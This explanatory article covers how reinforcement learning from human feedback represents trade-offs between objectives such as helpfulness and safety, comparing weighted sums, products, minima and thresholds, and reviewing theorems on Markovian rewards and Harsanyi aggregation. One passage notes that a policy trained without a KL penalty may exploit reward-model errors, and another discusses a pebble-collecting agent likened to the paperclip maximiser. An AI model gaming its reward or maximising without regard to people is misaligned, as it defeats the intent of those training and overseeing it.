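# Learning rewards from human preferences when several objectives combine non-linearly

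## How trade-offs enter a reward learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of behaviour instead of a goal that a programmer writes in advance. People compare two behaviours and choose the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from many such choices to score any behaviour, and the AI system then trains to earn high scores. RLHF suits tasks in which good work is easy to recognise but hard to define, and it has become a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

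People usually want several things from a behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes turning OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was meant to follow instructions and be helpful, honest and harmless. Each of these three qualities is an objective, meaning something people value and can score separately. Objectives often conflict. A full answer to a question about drug doses may be more helpful but less safe than a cautious one. Anyone who compares the two answers has to trade helpfulness against safety, and the reward model has to represent that trade-off. Researchers disagree about what form the trade-off should take and whether comparisons contain enough information to learn it correctly.

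### From comparisons to a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, a trajectory is one complete run of situations and actions, and the return is the total reward over that run. For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the response, so a trajectory is often a single prompt and response.

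*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the procedure to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Human judges watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and could prefer one, call them equally good, or declare them impossible to compare. A preference counted as a full vote for one clip and a tie as half a vote for each. The researchers dropped the pairs that judges could not compare, so the reward model never learned from those judgements. A comparison typically took three to five seconds, and each experiment with human judges needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

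Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to text in three steps. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate example responses written by hired labellers. Labellers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to score highly on the reward model. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

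The step from choices to scores needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, people choose each response half the time. If one response scores a point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, comparisons can't determine some features of the score, such as its zero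 point.

Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the observed choices were most probable, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. If y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the one that lost, the fitted r maximises the average over all comparisons of

log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

A comparison adds −0.05 to the sum of log-probabilities if the model gave the observed choice a 95% chance, and −3.0 if it gave that choice a 5% chance. Badly wrong predictions therefore influence the fit most. In practice, developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with a new one that produces a single number. Liu and colleagues point out that if only this last layer is trainable, training reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

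For behaviour that unfolds over several steps, Christiano and colleagues scored each step and added the scores over the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that people may not judge clips by that sum. Suppose one clip shows a speeding car about to hit a brick wall, and another shows a speeding car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, because the scrape lowers the second clip's score and the crash happens after the first clip ends, yet most viewers would probably prefer the second. The fitted reward thus depends on what the designer assumes about how people judge clips, as well as on which clips they chose.

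With r in hand, the developer trains the policy π. The usual target is

maximise E(r(x, y)) − τ · KL(π, π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy gives to them. The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before this stage of training, and τ sets how heavily that movement counts. Liu and colleagues explain that without a penalty of this sort the policy may drift a long way from where it started and exploit the reward model's errors.

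These formulas give each response a single score, with no separate terms for helpfulness and safety, so any trade-off the labellers made is implicit in that score. At best, as Lambert puts it in *The Nature of Preferences*, preference modelling "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". Writing out the dimensions helps show what this compression might do.

### Three responses and the Pareto front

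Suppose that three responses to the same prompt have the following scores out of ten, with helpfulness first and safety second:

A = (9, 1), B = (4, 4), C = (6, 3).

Response A is very helpful but barely safe, B is mediocre on both objectives, and C lies in between. One response Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, but C would dominate a fourth response, D = (5, 2), because C is better on both objectives. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so any outcome that is better than one of them on one objective is worse on another. A, B and C are on the front and D is not.

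We can use the front to rule out D without deciding how much safety is worth, but choosing among A, B and C requires a combination rule, a function f that turns several objective scores into one number. Some writers call f a utility function, while Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, call it a scalarization function. They regard it as close to unavoidable that the combined value should rise if an outcome improves on some objective and gets worse on none. Many rules meet this condition but rank A, B and C differently.

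### The main combination rules

The simplest rule is the weighted sum,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

in which each weight wᵢ states how much one point on that objective is worth. With equal weights of one, A scores 10, C scores 9 and B scores 8. A wins because its eight-point lead over safety in helpfulness more than pays for its near-zero safety. Other weights give other winners. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A is best for w above 0.4 and B for w below one third, which leaves C a narrow band between them.

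Some preferences cannot be represented by any weighted sum of the objectives. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company that can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. Suppose the sites yield (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4). For any two weights that add up to one, at least one of the specialised sites has a weighted sum of at least 5, while the mixed site's is always 4. An owner who prefers the mixed site, perhaps to satisfy two kinds of client, must be using a non-linear rule, whether or not the owner can state it.

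The product rule is the most familiar non-linear one:

f(x) = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ.

The product gives A a score of 9, B a score of 16 and C a score of 18, so C wins. A zero on any objective makes the product zero, however high the other scores are. Many authors take the n-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean. This changes the scores (3 for A, 4 for B, about 4.24 for C) but not their order. Economists call this rule Nash welfare when it is applied to people's levels of well-being instead of objectives. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) highlights the practical advantage that stretching the scale of one objective does not change which option is best. If safety is measured out of 100 instead of 10, the three responses score (9, 10), (4, 40) and (6, 30). The product still ranks C first, but the equal-weight sum now ranks B first instead of A.

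Multiplying scores requires them to be positive and to have a meaningful zero. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so an outcome that is terrible in two ways can look good. Raw Bradley–Terry scores do not have a meaningful zero.

The worst-case rule counts only the lowest score:

f(x) = min(x₁, …, xₙ).

Under the minimum rule, B wins with 4, ahead of C with 3 and A with 1. The rule gives (4, 4) and (9, 4) the same score, although the second is plainly better, so it fails the condition that Roijers and colleagues set. The usual fix is to break ties by the next-lowest score. The rule also assumes that a 4 for safety is comparable to a 4 for helpfulness. If safety were scored on the hundred-point scale above, A would win.

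These three rules belong to one family. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, work with the power mean,

M_p(x) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

defined for positive scores and for every p up to 1. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, which ranks options exactly as the equal-weight sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lowering p gives low scores more say. In the example A is best for p above roughly 0.7, C for p between −1 and 0.7, and B for anything below −1. At p = −1 itself, B and C tie at exactly 4. The winner changes abruptly at those two points, and Kim and colleagues warn of the same thing in full-scale problems, where a small change in p can lead to a very different policy.

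Two further rules do not allow smooth exchange between objectives. A threshold rule sets a minimum on one objective and maximises another among the options that meet it. If the rule is to choose the most helpful response with a safety score of at least 3, A is excluded and C beats B. Raising the threshold to 4 leaves only B, while lowering it to 1 lets A back in. Roijers and colleagues note that such a constraint takes absolute priority over the ordinary objectives, because any policy that violates it is worse than every policy that meets it. This can be too rigid. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe a mining company that could treat its delivery contracts as inviolable, but whose managers might accept a breach if the pay-off were high enough.

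Strict priority, or lexicographic order, compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break a tie. This favors B if safety comes first and A if helpfulness does. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weighted sum can reproduce strict priority for safety by giving it a weight of 11 and helpfulness a weight of 1, so that one point of safety outweighs any gain in helpfulness. If scores vary continuously, no finite weight is large enough, because the difference in safety can be arbitrarily small.

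| Rule | A = (9, 1) | B = (4, 4) | C = (6, 3) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 10 | 8 | 9 | A |
| Product | 9 | 16 | 18 | C |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 4 | 4.24 | C |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Safety at least 3, then most helpful | fails | 4 | 6 | C |
| Safety first, helpfulness breaks ties | 1 | 4 | 3 | B |

A developer can write such a rule explicitly into the training procedure. Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a separate preference model for each of a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness, using comparisons made by another language model. He then tried several formulas for combining the scores into a reward, including a weighted sum, a minimum and a geometric mean. For the weighted sum, he estimated the weights by logistic regression on a set of human preferences. In the more common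 procedure, which uses one reward model for everything, the developer doesn't specify f, so the network has to learn it from the labellers' choices.

The rule also affects how often people should choose each option under the Bradley–Terry model. When A is compared with C and the combined value is used as the score r, labellers who add should choose A 73% of the time, because it leads by one point. The geometric mean and the raw product both rank C above A, but they predict very different choice rates. Under the geometric mean, A trails by 1.24 points and labellers should choose it about 22% of the time. Under the raw product, it trails by nine points and they should choose it about once in 8,000 comparisons.

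### Averaging before or after combining

So far each option has had fixed scores. A policy rarely does, because its returns vary from run to run with chance in the environment and in its own choices. Scoring a policy therefore requires both combining the objectives and averaging over runs, and the order of these two steps matters.

Consider a policy that flips a coin. On heads its return is (10, 0), very helpful and not at all safe, and on tails it is (0, 10). The average return is (5, 5), and the product of those averages is 25. But on every single run the product is 0, so the average of the products is 0 too. Writing G for the vector of returns, the two calculations are

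combined average: f(E(G)), here 5 × 5 = 25

average of combined returns: E(f(G)), here (0 + 0)/2 = 0.

The combined average is called scalarized expected return (SER), and the average of combined returns is called expected scalarized return (ESR). A policy that delivers (4, 4) every time scores 16 on both. The coin-flipping policy scores higher under SER, with 25, but scores 0 under ESR. For two objectives under the product rule, ESR minus SER equals the covariance of the two returns. Covariance measures how far the returns rise and fall together, and here it is −25. Under a weighted sum, SER and ESR are equal because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This is one reason people who work only with linear rules can ignore the issue.

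The right order depends on how the policy will be used. Roijers and colleagues recommend averaging each objective first and then combining the averages when the same user relies on a policy many times and the returns accumulate. They recommend combining the objectives within each run before averaging when each run matters on its own, as it does for a patient who goes through a treatment once. A policy that gives one patient full relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither relief nor side effects may look excellent on average, even though neither patient had a good outcome.

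The rule can also be applied earlier, at every step within a run. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) compare this option with the other two in *It's a matter of timescale*. If a run has two steps with rewards (10, 0) and (0, 10), its return is (10, 10) and the product of the returns is 100, but the product at each step is 0. They argue for judging step by step with the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury grows faster than the force of impact, and many light bumps do not add up to one violent crash. They also argue that a single problem can need several timescales. A worker who handles toxic substances can be harmed by one large dose, a month's total or years of low exposure, and a schedule that guards against only one of these may do badly on the others.

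The standard target for language models, E(r(x, y)), already implies a choice between the two averages. It scores each response and then averages the scores, so if r implicitly combines objectives through a product or a minimum, the policy maximises the average of combined returns, with each response treated as its own run. A developer who instead multiplied average helpfulness by average safety across all conversations would be using the combined average. By that measure, a chatbot that gives half its users helpfulness and safety scores of (10, 0) and the other half (0, 10) would rate above one that gives everybody (4, 4).

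There are four competing views on how to represent trade-offs of this kind. The first is that a single learned score is enough. The second is that objectives should be scored separately and the scores added. The third is that a high score on one objective must not make up for a very low score on another, and the fourth is that objectives should not be merged into one number at all. These views differ on how people actually combine objectives, what comparisons can reveal about the rule people use, whether training can find the best behaviour under that rule, and how much harm results from recovering the wrong reward.

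## The view that one learned score is enough

Supporters of a single learned score accept that people want several things at once. They argue that anyone who can rank outcomes consistently has already made the trade-offs, so one number per outcome can record the result. The best-known form of this idea is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. He proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward.

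Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to expressions in a language whose meanings are preferences. A reward of 7 has no meaning until we know how the reward function ranks behaviours. This partly answers the complaint that helpfulness and safety have no common unit, because the score only has to put outcomes in the right order and, where chance plays a part, space them correctly.

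Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further in *Reward is enough*, conjecturing that intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. They devote little space to conflicting objectives. They write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. It can also come from human feedback, which suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define.

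Supporters of this view use AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, as their main example. Earlier researchers had treated Go openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence without anyone specifying how to weigh them. A reward model might do something similar if labellers judge whole responses and the network learns how much safety to give up for a gain in helpfulness. But influence and territory matter in Go only as means to winning, and the rules settle who has won. People value helpfulness and safety for their own sake, and no rule settles which response is better, so a single score can only be as good as the labellers' judgements.

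### What a ranking must satisfy

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when one number is enough. They considered rankings of lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, and set four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
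- **Independence:** a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and Z to the same coin flip between B and Z, whatever Z is.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking meets all four conditions if and only if some function u gives every outcome a number such that the lottery with the higher average u always ranks higher. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary.

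The four conditions don't require a person to add objectives. Someone can satisfy them by multiplying helpfulness by safety within each run, or taking the lower of the two, and then averaging the results across runs. At this stage, the average of combined returns therefore fits the reward hypothesis, however non-linear the combining rule is.

One learned score usually can't represent an objective that combines averages non-linearly. Suppose a developer requires average safety of at least 3 and, subject to that, wants the highest average helpfulness. With scores written as (helpfulness, safety), the developer prefers always giving response B = (4, 4) to always giving A = (9, 1), because A is not safe enough. Now suppose that a random half of all prompts get a flat refusal, scored (0, 9), under either policy. The averages become (4.5, 5) with A and (2, 6.5) with B. Both policies now meet the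 safety requirement, so the developer prefers A, which is more helpful. Adding the same refusals to both policies has reversed the preference, which breaks independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that constraints on averages can break both independence and continuity. It concludes that such objectives do not always count as goals in the paper's sense. That position is consistent, but it excludes a common engineering requirement, such as keeping unsafe responses below 1% on average.

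Strict priority for safety violates continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) imagine an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one, so no mixture that includes it can tie with a safe outcome. They show that this preference needs two numbers, compared in order: the probability of staying safe, then the ordinary reward. The weight of 11 that reproduced strict priority for whole-number scores fails for lotteries, because their average scores vary continuously. Still, few everyday trade-offs are this strict. People who drive to the shops, for example, accept a small risk of death for convenience.

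Completeness fails when a person cannot compare two options. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this from being equally happy with an apple or a banana, which the conditions allow. They answer the objection that people are often inconsistent by arguing that a person's goals may be rational even if their behaviour is not. This answer is weaker when a reward model has to learn the goals from that behaviour.

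### Scoring a whole response once

The view works best in the standard setting for chatbots, where the reward model scores a complete response once. Write h(x, y) for the helpfulness of response y to prompt x, and s(x, y) for its safety. For any combination rule f,

r(x, y) = f(h(x, y), s(x, y))

is just another function of the prompt and the response, and therefore a legitimate reward. If f is the product, for example, a policy that maximises average reward chooses C from the three example responses.

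A large enough network can approximate any continuous function of its inputs, so it can fit a product or a smooth threshold without computing h and s separately or being told which rule people use. If labellers also care about honesty, their choices make the score reflect it, even if no developer listed it as an objective. The relative weight of the objectives can also depend on the prompt, which is one of the inputs, so safety can count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a limerick. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues similarly that the many drives of animals do not refute the reward hypothesis, because the state can include whatever changes the drives' relative weight.

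A single reward cannot reproduce a non-linear rule applied to averages across responses. Suppose a policy flips a biased coin and gives a response that scores (10, 0) on two objectives with probability p, and one that scores (0, 10) otherwise. The product of the two average scores is 100p(1 − p), which peaks at p = ½. The average of any single reward is linear in p, so it cannot have its only peak at p = ½.

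### When rewards arrive step by step

An AI agent takes many actions to book a trip or repair a program. Reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a Markovian reward, R(s, a), which depends only on the current state s and action a. Efficient algorithms rely on this form, but it limits which trade-offs the reward can express.

Take a task with two steps. At each step the agent can earn one point of helpfulness (H) or one point of safety (S), and the state is the same both times. Under the worst-case rule, HS and SH both end at (1, 1) and score 1, while HH and SS score 0. A Markovian reward assigns a value a to H and b to S. For HS to beat HH, b must exceed a. For SH to beat SS, a must exceed b. No values of a and b satisfy both conditions, because the best second action depends on which point the agent earned first, and the reward doesn't take that into account.

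Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition that a ranking must meet, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two histories may shrink the gap in value between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, but may not otherwise change it. With this fifth condition, the value of any history h obeys

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

and a Markovian reward r exists. They prove that the five conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The worst-case rule fails the fifth, because a single H and a single S are both worth 0 alone but differ by a full point after an H.

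Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, state the main objection as a theorem. They start with k Markovian rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, one for each objective. For each policy π, let Jᵢ(π) be its average return on objective i, with later rewards discounted by a fixed factor per step. A multi-objective rule takes these k averages and ranks all policies. When can one Markovian reward, in the same environment and with the same discount, rank every pair of policies the same way? Only if some weights exist for which

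R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

produces that ranking.

The proof represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The average return under any Markovian reward is a linear function of these frequencies. Suppose R reproduces the multi-objective ranking. That ranking depends only on J₁, …, Jₖ, so two policies with the same values for all of these must also have the same average return under R. The average return under R must then be a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ plus a constant, because any linear function that changes only when at least one of k other linear functions changes has this form. The result extends John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on adding up individuals' utilities.

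Skalse and Abate then show that four familiar rules are inexpressible except in degenerate cases.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a Markovian reward can still express it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the first objective, then by the next to break ties | No two objectives conflict in a non-trivial way: each is constant, or ranks policies the same way as another or exactly the opposite way |
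| Worst case | By the lowest average return | One objective is the lowest for every policy |
| Number of thresholds met | By how many objectives reach their minimum | No threshold separates any two policies |
| Constraint | By one objective, once another reaches its minimum | Every policy meets the minimum, none exceeds it, or both objectives rank policies alike |

The product is not on their list, but their general result covers it whenever the averages can vary independently.

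This theorem concerns the combined average, and a second theorem in the same work concerns individual runs. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. So no Markovian reward can make an agent risk-averse by, for instance, turning an existing return into its logarithm. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. Text generation has this shape if the state is the whole transcript so far. Skalse and Abate object that building a reward that uses this exception requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not carry over to another environment. The first objection has less force against a reward model that learns from whole transcripts than against a hand-written reward.

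### Replies to the theorem and what they cost

One reply is that a reward only has to make the right policy optimal, not rank every policy correctly. If the right policy always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other is enough, as Skalse and Abate themselves prove. But to write this reward, the developer must already know the best policy. The reward also does little to rank policies that fall just short of the best one, and training in a complex environment rarely finds the exact optimum. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. Specifying only the best route to the goal does not distinguish an agent that stands still from one that walks into the fire.

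A Markovian reward also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" the only optimal policy, because a scalar reward always has a deterministic optimum as well. This matters for rules applied to averages, which may favour a mixture, as the product did at p = ½.

A more constructive reply is to enlarge the state so that it records the totals collected so far. The agent can then receive, at each step, the change in the combined value:

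reward = f(totals after the step) − f(totals before it).

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final value of f minus its initial value. In the two-step example, the first action receives a reward of 0, and the second receives 1 if it supplies the missing objective. Bowling and colleagues use the same construction for any ranking that meets the first four conditions, but they concede that it may require complete memory of the past, which a limited agent may not have. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on general histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

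Running totals are more compact. Mertens and colleagues add them to the state in their toxic-exposure example, and Abel and Ho point to recent methods that track a running "stock" of reward so that an agent can keep its return within a chosen range. Searching for a good policy still takes more computation with the larger state. Keeping explicit totals also means scoring each objective separately, which loses part of the appeal of a single score. A chatbot whose state already contains the full transcript avoids separate scoring if its network can infer the totals from the text. A larger state never lets a single score capture a rule about averages across runs, because one run's history does not contain those averages.

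The remaining reply is to give one reward at the end, as AlphaZero's designers did. Any combination of the final totals is then allowed. For a single chatbot response this has no drawback, because the end is the only step. For longer tasks, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley list several drawbacks in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. Feedback becomes sparse, so learning slows. If chance affects the outcome, the agent still needs the running totals to choose its next action well. It can pursue only the average of the combined returns, not the combination of the average returns. Silver and colleagues themselves regard intermediate feedback as essential for long or endless streams of experience. Rewarding changes in f as they occur can make feedback less sparse, but not always by much. Under the product rule, for example, an agent that has accumulated plenty of helpfulness but no safety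 has still received no reward.

### The reply to Silver

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) answered Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They take "weighted combinations of objectives" to mean weighted sums, and object that some good compromises are not optimal under any set of weights. This is a sound criticism of weighted sums, but it does not apply to a learned score that combines objectives non-linearly within each response. Their point about strict priority also applies to such a score, because no single number can fully represent strict priority.

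The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case that a general reward-maximiser would cover. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a reward vector with one entry. They also cite evidence from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and the relative value of food and water changes with hunger and thirst. This is good evidence that brains keep several signals, but weaker evidence against a single score, because a score can depend on how hungry the animal is.

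Vamplew and colleagues start their safety argument with an example from *Reward is enough*, an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. Silver and colleagues imagine the agent learning to use tools, persuade people and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues think it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine consumes everything to make paperclips. But the danger comes mainly from what the pebble reward leaves out. A single score learned from people's judgements can penalise harm to bystanders if the judges notice the harm and the model learns to predict their disapproval.

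The case for separate scores is stronger when preferences change. An agent that learns from a vector of rewards can prepare policies for many trade-offs and switch between them, whereas an agent with one combined reward has to learn again when that reward changes. Separate scores can also allow more useful explanations, for example that a robot took a route a few seconds slower because it halved the risk of hitting someone. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that multi-objective methods generally need more computation and are less mature. A developer with a single learned score avoids these drawbacks, but cannot simply increase the weight on safety after a serious incident, because the model has no separate weight for safety.

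## The view that objectives should be scored separately and added

When the reward is a weighted sum of separate scores for each objective, anyone can inspect the weight on safety. If the policy turns out to be reckless, the developer can increase that weight and retrain the policy without asking labellers for new comparisons. A weighted sum also suits standard algorithms because, as Skalse and Abate proved, a Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking based on several average returns only if the ranking uses a weighted sum of those returns. The oldest argument for adding derives the sum from premises about consistent preference.

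### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to the objectives of an artificial agent, and *A fungibility theorem* makes a similar argument about one person's several values. For objectives, the premises are:

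- Each objective, taken alone, ranks lotteries in a way that meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The overall ranking meets those conditions too.
- If two lotteries are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall. This premise is called Pareto indifference.

It follows that the overall value of any lottery is

V = c + w₁V₁ + … + wₖVₖ,

with the same weights in every state and for every policy. The first two premises make V and each Vᵢ linear in the probabilities, and the third means that V can change only when some Vᵢ does. The weighted sum then follows by the same step as in Skalse and Abate's proof. Ruling out negative weights takes a further condition, that improving an objective never makes the whole worse.

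Anyone who rejects adding must therefore reject a premise. For example, take two lotteries over (helpfulness, safety), each decided by a fair coin flip. The first gives (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the second gives (10, 10) or (0, 0). Each objective has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0 in both lotteries, so Pareto indifference implies that they are equally good. Multiplying the scores within each response and then averaging violates Pareto indifference, because it values the first lottery at 0 and the second at 50. Multiplying the average scores instead values both at 25, which respects Pareto indifference but violates independence, because a coin flip between two options worth 0 is then worth 25.

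Pareto indifference is plausible for a society, where each member cares about their own prospects, but much less plausible for two qualities of a single response, because a user usually needs an answer that is both helpful and safe. The theorem is best read as showing that a non-linear rule gives up Pareto indifference, and there is good reason to do so for objectives within one response.

Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the Pareto conditions nearly hold, the overall value differs from some weighted sum by at most half the amount by which the conditions are relaxed. The product of two ten-point scores departs much further from these conditions, since the two lotteries above differ by 50 points. The closest weighted sum, 5x + 5y − 25, differs from the product by 25 points whenever each score is either 0 or 10.

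The theorem also applies only to scores whose averages correctly rank lotteries on each objective, so it doesn't justify adding whatever scores a developer has. As Pitis explains, a non-linear transformation destroys that property. Some rules that look non-linear can be written as sums on another scale. For outcomes without chance, log x + log y ranks positive scores exactly as their product does. The minimum can't be written as a sum on any scale. When safety is 1, raising helpfulness from 2 to 3 doesn't change the minimum, but when safety is 5, it raises the minimum by one point. A sum of separate scores would rise by the same amount in both cases.

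Even if all the premises hold, the sum may be awkward to optimise. Pitis describes an agent that gets 0.5 for each step of play and 0.3 for each step of work. Each step of delay halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing forever is worth 1.00, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans. Pitis proves that Markovian objectives with different discount factors cannot in general be combined into one Markovian reward without such conflicts. He proposes enlarging the state, which adds one parameter per objective. The problem disappears if all objectives share a discount factor.

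### What explicit weights make easier

Fitting is simple when the developer already has the objective scores, because only the weights remain to be learned. Training is then logistic regression on the differences between two responses' scores, as it is when only the last layer of a reward model is trainable. The log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. With noisy answers, the best weights are also unique if the score differences span all k dimensions.

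This can take little data. Suppose that labellers compare three responses, A = (9, 1), B = (4, 4) and C = (6, 3), and choose A over C 73% of the time and C over B equally often. The combined scores in each pair then differ by one point, so 3w₁ − 2w₂ = 1 and 2w₁ − w₂ = 1, which gives w₁ = w₂ = 1. If labellers add the scores, they should choose A over B about 88% of the time, and a very different rate would show that they don't.

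Explicit weights are easy to interpret only if the units are clear. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes a long-standing criticism of Harsanyi's theorem that the weights cannot be separated from the scales of the utilities. Doubling every safety score and halving the weight on safety changes no decision. A weight of 3 on a neural network's safety score therefore means little by itself, but a user can accept or dispute a weight of three dollars per minute saved.

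Users can also change the weights after training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives conditions under which it is better to apply preferences after training than during it. Building one user's priorities into training can lead an algorithm to learn fewer distinctions, and later adjustments cannot recover the ones it missed. The main proofs concern predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, though Gans extends the reasoning to RLHF. The proofs also assume that users apply their preferences well. When that takes too much mental effort, building the preferences in can be better. This is a concern for a chatbot whose users set the weights with several sliders.

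The extra data needed for this flexibility can be modest. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, studied problems with finitely many states, unknown dynamics and m known rewards, where a single dataset had to be sufficient for finding a near-optimal policy for every weighting of the rewards. Apart from smaller factors, the number of simulator queries needed in the worst case grows in proportion to 1 + log m, until 1 + log m reaches the number of states, after which it stops growing. With at least four states, going from two objectives to twenty multiplies the number of queries by about 2.4. In RLHF, however, the reward for each objective is usually not known in advance.

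### Learning the parts when the weights are given

Comparisons of overall quality cannot determine both the separate scores and their weights. Suppose a labeller values h + s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety. A model with the scores h + 2s and h, each weighted by one half, also totals h + s, so it predicts the same choices. Recent methods therefore supply either the weights or the scores and learn the other.

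Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, supply the weights. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment and stores its experience.
2. A teacher compares pairs of short clips from that experience under several stated sets of weights. Each round uses 300 pairs and ten sets of weights, which makes 3,000 answers.
3. A neural network with one output per objective learns to predict the answers. It applies the Bradley–Terry model to the weighted sum of its outputs.
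4. The network rescores the stored experience, and the agent trains a policy that takes the weights as an input.

Varying the weights makes it possible to learn each objective's reward separately, because the answer to a question that puts all the weight on safety depends only on safety. But these questions would be hard for a human teacher, who would have to say which clip is better if safety counted for exactly 30%. In the experiments, the teacher was a program that calculated each answer from the true rewards.

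Mu and colleagues compared their agent with an "oracle" agent trained directly on the true rewards. In a submarine treasure hunt, the two had similar average weighted returns. In a task with six nutrients, their agent matched the oracle's average and beat its hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of outcomes the learned policies dominate. Its hypervolume was lower than the oracle's in a task about gathering gold and gems, where rewards are rare. It beat the oracle's average return in simulations of energy storage and highway driving, which the researchers attribute to the flexibility of preferences. But their teacher judged only by the true rewards, so its comparisons cannot have contained better information about the goal than the oracle had. The learned reward may have been easier to optimise, or the oracle may have trained badly. In the highway simulation, the oracle's performance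 fell sharply after an early rise and recovered only slowly.

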